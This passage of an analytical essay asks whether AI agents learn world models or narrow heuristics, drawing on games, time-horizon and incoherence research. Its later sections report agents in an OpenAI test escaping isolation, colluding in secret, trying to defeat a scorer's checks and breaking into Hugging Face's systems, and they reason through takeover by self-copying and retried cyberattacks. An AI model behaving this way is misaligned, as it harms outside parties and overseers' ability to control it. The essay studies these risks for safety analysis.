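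Even this network didn't have a proper map. Two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination should allow the same onward turns, but the network often treated them differently. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its directions, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they drew another map from correct directions with errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one. These failures are consistent with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem covers only agents that stay competent from whatever state they reach.

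A later study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), suggests that such networks contain more of a map than the drawings imply. It used a harsh version of the test on 10,000 rides, replacing the network's choice 75% of the time with the legal move the network rated least likely. The network still stopped at its destination on 63.6% of rides. A single forced move did not immediately disrupt its record of its position, but repeated forced moves led to long, improbable rides far from the destination, on which that record became faint. When the researchers edited the record, the network recovered. It seems to have had a general way of tracking its position that worked poorly in unfamiliar conditions, which is hard to classify as either a map or a set of memorised routes.

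### Planets without gravity

Vafa and a different group of co-authors looked for a compact law instead of a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a network on 10 million sequences of planetary orbits, and it learned to predict accurately where the planets would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a nonsensical law that differed for each portion of the data. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

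This matters most when the goal changes. Kepler's laws are enough to forecast the position of Mars, but an engineer who wants to swing a probe past Jupiter needs to know the force at every point of a path that no planet follows. A network with separate rules for separate portions of its data has no rule for such a path. The extra training may have failed to bring out knowledge that the network had. But if the network had been using a single law, the researchers would have recovered the same law everywhere.

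### Go programs after their repairs

When Go programs had a weakness, people worked to repair it. The ring attack of 2022 worked against other programs as well as KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that a Go expert on their team used it without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. KataGo's developer kept adding positions from such attacks to its training, but this helped only partly.

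A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attacker, and from another that gets KataGo to give away two stones. Tseng and colleagues then trained a further attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attack won more often against an unpatched program, so the patches probably narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each patch left KataGo vulnerable to other rings, just as a rule for handling expired passwords doesn't help with an unknown file format.

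The taxi, orbit and Go results date from 2022 to 2025, and all come from systems that learned a single domain and then stopped learning. These systems could fail repeatedly at the detour or the ring because nothing that happened during the test changed their rules. Current agents can at least write down what went wrong and read it later.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

A benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation tests this directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March 2026 as the third in a series, begun by Chollet, that measures how efficiently systems acquire skills rather than how many they have. The benchmark consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels recombine what earlier ones taught. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the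 organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. Because most of the games are secret, developers can't easily build a library of rules for them.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people took on their first try. If the human figure for a level is h and the agent takes a actions, completing the level earns (h/a)², capped at 1.15. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. For example, a game might have three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. If an agent matches the human figure on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and doesn't finish the third, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

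At the launch in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Squaring lowers the score so sharply for slower agents that even an agent that cleared every level would score about 0.5% if it took 14 times as many actions as a person. Some of the difficulty may also have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. However, the text versions could not reproduce all of the spatial logic, so they may have been easier for that reason.

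By September the best score on the same minimal set-up was 62.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

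The taxi network could not check its predictions in this way. Astra had no rules for the particular game when it started, so a stock of such rules can't explain its success. Someone who favors the library explanation could still answer that Astra has very broad heuristics, such as "write down what changed" and "test the rule before relying on it". These would be rules for making rules, and a library that can chain them to model an unfamiliar game differs little from a planner.

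### The dispute over harnesses

Most people heard about Astra's score of 99.9%, which it got with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that provides its tools and manages what it remembers. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer designed. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

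The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including the site's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity", because it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 96% figure, like the 99.9%, comes from the Provider Adapter. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, in tests with about 500 members of the public.

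The Standard harness is better for comparing models and tracking progress since March. But to judge how much harm a system could do, we should look at the whole system that somebody is likely to run, including its memory. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many of its failures on the Standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out. An agent that forgets which attempts have failed will repeat them, however good it is at thinking of new ones. If that explains the difference, a developer can help an agent recover from failed attempts much more often without changing the model.

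ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The games also have no opponent who adapts to stop the player, as the attackers did in Go. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud while playing, notes that good harnesses now reach the top of the scale on the public games, and calls for benchmarks that test recovery, among other things. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a system can discover and reach new goals, but weaker evidence that it can recover from setbacks that somebody causes on purpose.

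### Which goals models choose

The designers of an ARC-AGI-3 game decide what counts as winning, even if the player has to discover it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, instead let the player choose the goal. In their game, an apprentice alchemist picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by choosing ingredients in the right order. Easy potions need two ingredients and hard ones need four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After 144 free turns, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes can be inferred from the others.

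The researchers compared 175 people with five language models that each played 50 times. People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. They brewed the right potion on 40% of their free turns and 64% of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but dropped sharply in the test, because they had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly perfect test scores on the six potions, and it spread its choices more like people did.

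Most of the models also favoured easy potions, and several favoured whichever potion came first in the list. Choosing by position looks like a narrow heuristic with no aim behind it, as Belrose and Pope would expect. Brewing the same potion repeatedly is harder to interpret. It might be a habit, or it might be the steady pursuit of a single goal, such as seeing the message that the brew has succeeded. GPT-5 showed no preference for any position in the list, so its repetition is at least as likely to be goal pursuit as habit. Nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe, so repeating one was not a mistake.

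These were models from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 had a somewhat smaller drop in the test but chose much the same goals. Results from the newer GPT-5.4, which played the version made for people through a web browser, did not change the researchers' conclusions. The study gives some reason to think that models can get better at reaching goals faster than they develop a settled way of choosing them. That fits the view that broad competence need not bring broad goals, although a game with six potions is a limited test for such goals.

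### A half-life for agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tests them on much longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success four times in five.

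The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

If an agent fails at a constant rate over time, a 50% chance of finishing one day's work means a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to the 15 minutes METR measured.

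Ord took the good fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The repair formula gives some reason to doubt this. If 2% of steps fail and the system repairs none of the failures, its success rate halves every 34 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate halves every 346 steps. The curve has the same shape in both cases, so a steady repair rate lengthens both horizons without changing their ratio. The shape changes only if failures or repairs become more or less likely as the task goes on.

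Transcripts give more direct evidence about recovery. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, compared 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 failed runs by a newer model. GPT-4 often repeated the action that had failed, while the newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

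### Whether uneven skills explain the gap

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, does not fit Ord's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, on METR's original set of tasks. Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

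Some of the gap could be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, it would imply an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, and estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, but a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

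Uneven skills are a better explanation, and they don't require Ord to be wrong about any single task. Suppose that an agent is good at 60% of tasks, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and bad at the other 40%, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its average success rate is then

S(t) = 0.6 × 2^(−t/1000) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30),

which is 80% at 27 minutes and 49% at 289 minutes. These made-up numbers reproduce both of the measured horizons almost exactly, with a constant failure rate on every task. The weak tasks drag down the success rate at short lengths. By five hours the agent fails nearly all of them, and what remains is its strong performance on the others.

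METR's data show signs of such a mixture. One reader noticed that Opus 4.5 completed only about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, most of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. No failure rate per minute could by itself produce more success on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

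We would expect this pattern from a library that has good rules for some tasks and none for others. A planner that knows a lot about databases and little about networks would also produce it, so it doesn't show which kind of system GPT-5 is. It does suggest that retrying helps less than the average success rate implies. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but retrying doesn't help on the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

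Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the curve. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is less than 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is nearer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled that it wasn't.

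Mixing tasks of uneven difficulty can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time, even if the rate is constant within each task. An agent still working after two hours is probably on a task where it rarely fails. If the rate did fall within a task, an agent that survived the early stages would be increasingly likely to finish. Ord noted the possible effect of mixing tasks in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises during a task.

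Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs will both succeed 25% of the time, but if it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, both will succeed 50% of the time. Repeated runs can therefore show how much of the pattern comes from differences between tasks. Using this method on METR's records, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five most capable models in the original set, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested that failure rates rise.

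The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficulty varies by the same amount among short tasks as among long ones. It disappears on the larger set if Zhao includes only tasks for which METR timed people directly. A rising rate might mean that errors compound and the agent fails to repair them, or only that a task twice as long for a person is more than twice as hard for an AI. Zhao suggests testing these explanations by cutting one task to several lengths, running each version many times and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers. Inserting both familiar and unfamiliar errors would also measure the two repair rates needed for the calculation about 100 steps.

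In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks also have no opponents, so the horizons measure how well agents get past ordinary faults. An agent may also complete one particular kind of long task every time, even if its average on long tasks is much lower.

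## Whether unreliable behaviour can still cause a catastrophe

An agent that fails at most long tasks could still cause a catastrophe if one success is enough. How much its failures protect people depends partly on whether they vary between attempts. The effects of varied failures may partly cancel out, but another attempt may also succeed. If the agent fails the same way each time, it keeps getting stuck at the same point, or keeps doing the same wrong thing until the damage adds up.

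### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence that smarter agents behave less coherently came from people's opinions. He and other researchers have since measured something narrower, which is how much a model's errors change when it tries the same task again. Hägele and colleagues split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if every answer is wrong in the same way, and 1 if the errors average out to zero.

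Over many software tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that the model has just failed. The researchers gave each model the same 500 programming problems 30 times and recorded which unit tests, small automatic checks, its code passed. Suppose a model passes a certain test on a fraction p of its attempts, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, the chance that a fresh attempt passes that test.

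High incoherence therefore helps safety because a model's errors don't all push towards one wrong outcome, but it also means that a model that fails can often succeed by trying again.

### What the measurements found

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all current in summer 2025. Besides programming, they answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about their attitudes to things like being modified.

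In every setting, errors were more incoherent on the problems where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These problems were also harder, so the researchers compared each model's attempts at the same problem, splitting them at the median length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer ones were much more incoherent. One critic suggested that the questions might cause this rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

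The results on model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. Their errors were somewhat less coherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

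Hägele and colleagues take all this as some evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's prediction that AI failures will look like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an important exception for cases where training rewards the wrong thing. They think their own tasks had little of this problem, but worry that where it exists, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve.

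### Objections to the study

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Under it, a model that makes hardly any errors counts as almost completely incoherent if its variance, though tiny, is far larger than its bias, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that the smallest networks in the imitation task missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their failures are little evidence about capable systems with the wrong aim. He thinks most of the experiments on size showed coherence staying the same or improving.

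One of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" was confusing, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Another defended the approach, arguing that a model whose deviations differ between attempts is safer than one that always deviates towards the same outcome.

That defence is reasonable if many separate attempts have to work together, but weaker if one attempt can do the harm alone. The study compares errors between attempts, so it doesn't show whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. Suppose an agent skilfully pursued a different unwanted goal for a week each time it ran. Its errors would count as highly incoherent, but any one of those runs could be dangerous.

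The link between long attempts and varied errors is the study's firmest result, but its cause is uncertain. Another reader suspected that models mostly lose track of information from early in a long task. If so, repeating that information just before an important decision should remove many of the errors. Developers could then make agents much more reliable without changing the model, as better memory handling seems to have done for GPT-6 Astra.

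### Models that don't use all their abilities

A model can also fail at something it is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They first tested a model on the separate parts of a task, then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Its score is

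(actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The tasks involved stacking up to five blocks of unknown height. Each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height, but the models could measure as often as they liked. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2 cm.

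The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then moved on after one. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of its full ability.

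The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. In a further test, a tower collapsed during construction and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable property of a model, although all the tests used toy blocks.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models worked towards the goal in the prompt. A model may have stopped measuring early because its training also rewarded short answers. Whatever the reason, unused ability is a poor safeguard, because developers have a strong incentive to train models to use it. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could use their measure as a training target.

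### The Hugging Face incident

By the summer of 2026, some agents were very persistent. In July, while OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to an internal research model.

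OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

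OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, though they should have been unable to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, so a measure of average behaviour could easily have missed them.

The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that would work on every task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get past this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place.

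Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

The effort also continued with little loss when an agent's run ended, because the others already had its results. The agent that had started the main exchange of messages passed its research to another agent with the same task, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. New agents joined over the following days, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

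Hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief, but they had been exchanging messages, so we can't count them as hundreds of independent attempts. This makes the case weaker evidence than it first appears against the prediction that failures on long tasks will be incoherent. Hägele and colleagues had also made an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, which would include training an agent to get passing scores by any means.

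### Goal pursuit or trained habits

The agents in METR's account are easy to describe as pursuing a goal. They kept returning to the same target, changed their approach when something failed, and divided the work. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. This behaviour counts as wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense, at least for the few days the effort lasted.

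Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. This might suggest a goal beyond each agent's own score, but some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

Trained habits could also explain the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. If training sometimes rewarded this, the agents may have learned a few broad habits, such as looking for weaknesses in a test when the task seems impossible, and asking for help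 when it is available. An impossible task would trigger the first habit, and messages from other agents would trigger the second. Such habits could keep hundreds of agents busy for days even if none had an aim beyond the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning among its remedies. These changes fit the second explanation, but developers would also want to change the training of a model that had acquired an unwanted goal.

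The agents' false belief suggests a way to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give new agents the same impossible tasks and convincing evidence that nobody checks how they get their answers. Agents that pursue only a passing score should use the first cheat they find and stop. If they keep investigating the scorer, habit, or perhaps a goal other than the score, is a better explanation. The researchers could then give the agents equally frustrating work with no scorer, where habits specific to tests should largely disappear.

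Training records would help too. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Good behaviour in a follow-up test would be weaker evidence, because agents with a lasting aim might hide that aim.

The damage to Hugging Face was the same whether the cause was habit or a lasting goal, but the two explanations give us different reasons to worry about the next incident. If it was habit, we should expect trouble mainly in situations that resemble a test the agent can't pass honestly. An agent with a lasting goal could cause trouble wherever people or safeguards stand in its way.

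### What retries do to a low success rate

The July agents had days to keep trying, which can matter a great deal. If an agent succeeded at some harmful task on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

The 30% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed it in 6 of 10.

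Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, ten more independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

The simulation had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed attempt may alert somebody who closes the gap or disconnects the attacker. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure ends the whole effort. The chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on attempts, is

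p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p at 30% and q at 50%, this is 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%. The table compares three success rates.

| Chance per attempt | Ten independent attempts | Unlimited attempts, 10% of failures end the effort | Unlimited attempts, 50% of failures end the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 97% | 81% | 46% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 94% | 75% |

Stopping an agent after a failure helps most when the agent is still unreliable. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the agent stopped, and it otherwise tries again, an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts has a 75% chance, because it often succeeds before a failure exposes it.

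The calculation also assumes that an agent that fails against a network could succeed on a later attempt. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts against half of all networks and never against the other half, its average is still 30%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen network give it only about a 50% chance of success. In April, Mythos Preview failed every attempt at AISI's second simulation, of an industrial system. By May, the newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The next version of a model may therefore succeed at a task even if retrying with the current one never works.

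Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 had also completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a good reason not to treat success against an undefended simulation as a forecast of disaster. But we can't tell how much the absence of a catastrophe was due to defenders, the model's safeguards, or a lack of people trying to cause one.

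### One success or lasting control

Some harms need only one success. An agent that steals a weapon design or wipes a hospital's only patient records has done the damage even if its next hundred actions are useless. Defenders must therefore be reliable even when the agent is not. If they stop 99.9% of attempts, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed.

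Taking lasting control of something is much harder for an unreliable agent. If an agent has a 99% chance each day of keeping control of a power grid against people trying to take it back, it has a 2.6% chance of keeping control for a year. At 99.9% a day, the chance is 69%. The argument that heuristics fail in ways that limit harm is therefore strongest for takeovers, where the agent has to keep succeeding, and weak for theft or sabotage.

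However, an agent might build lasting control from successes that don't need repeating. For example, it could copy itself onto three computers, so that defenders would have to remove all three copies at once. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being found each day, and the agent replaces a lost copy by the next day, defenders will find all three on the same day about once in a million days. The agent still has to replace copies, but an occasional failure no longer ends its control.

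### Failures that all copies share

That estimate assumes that defenders find each copy independently. If all three run the same model and have the same weakness, whoever finds one may know how to find the others, and making more copies might not help. The ring attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs, so even systems built by different people can share a weakness.

Correlated errors can turn an accident into a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent run local power grids, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly cutting off its area's power during a heatwave. If the errors are independent, about 100 areas lose power and their neighbours can help. If the same rule misfires everywhere in response to the same weather, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 10,000 areas lose power together. The average number of blackouts is the same in both cases,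 but in the second, any area that loses power has no neighbour able to help.

Adding more copies does little to prevent this. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. A company that uses several copies of one model to check each other's work will catch many random slips but few shared mistakes. In July, sharing information helped the agents make progress but did not correct their false belief about the scorer. A monitor built on a different model, or a person with the authority to disconnect the system, is less likely to make the same mistake.
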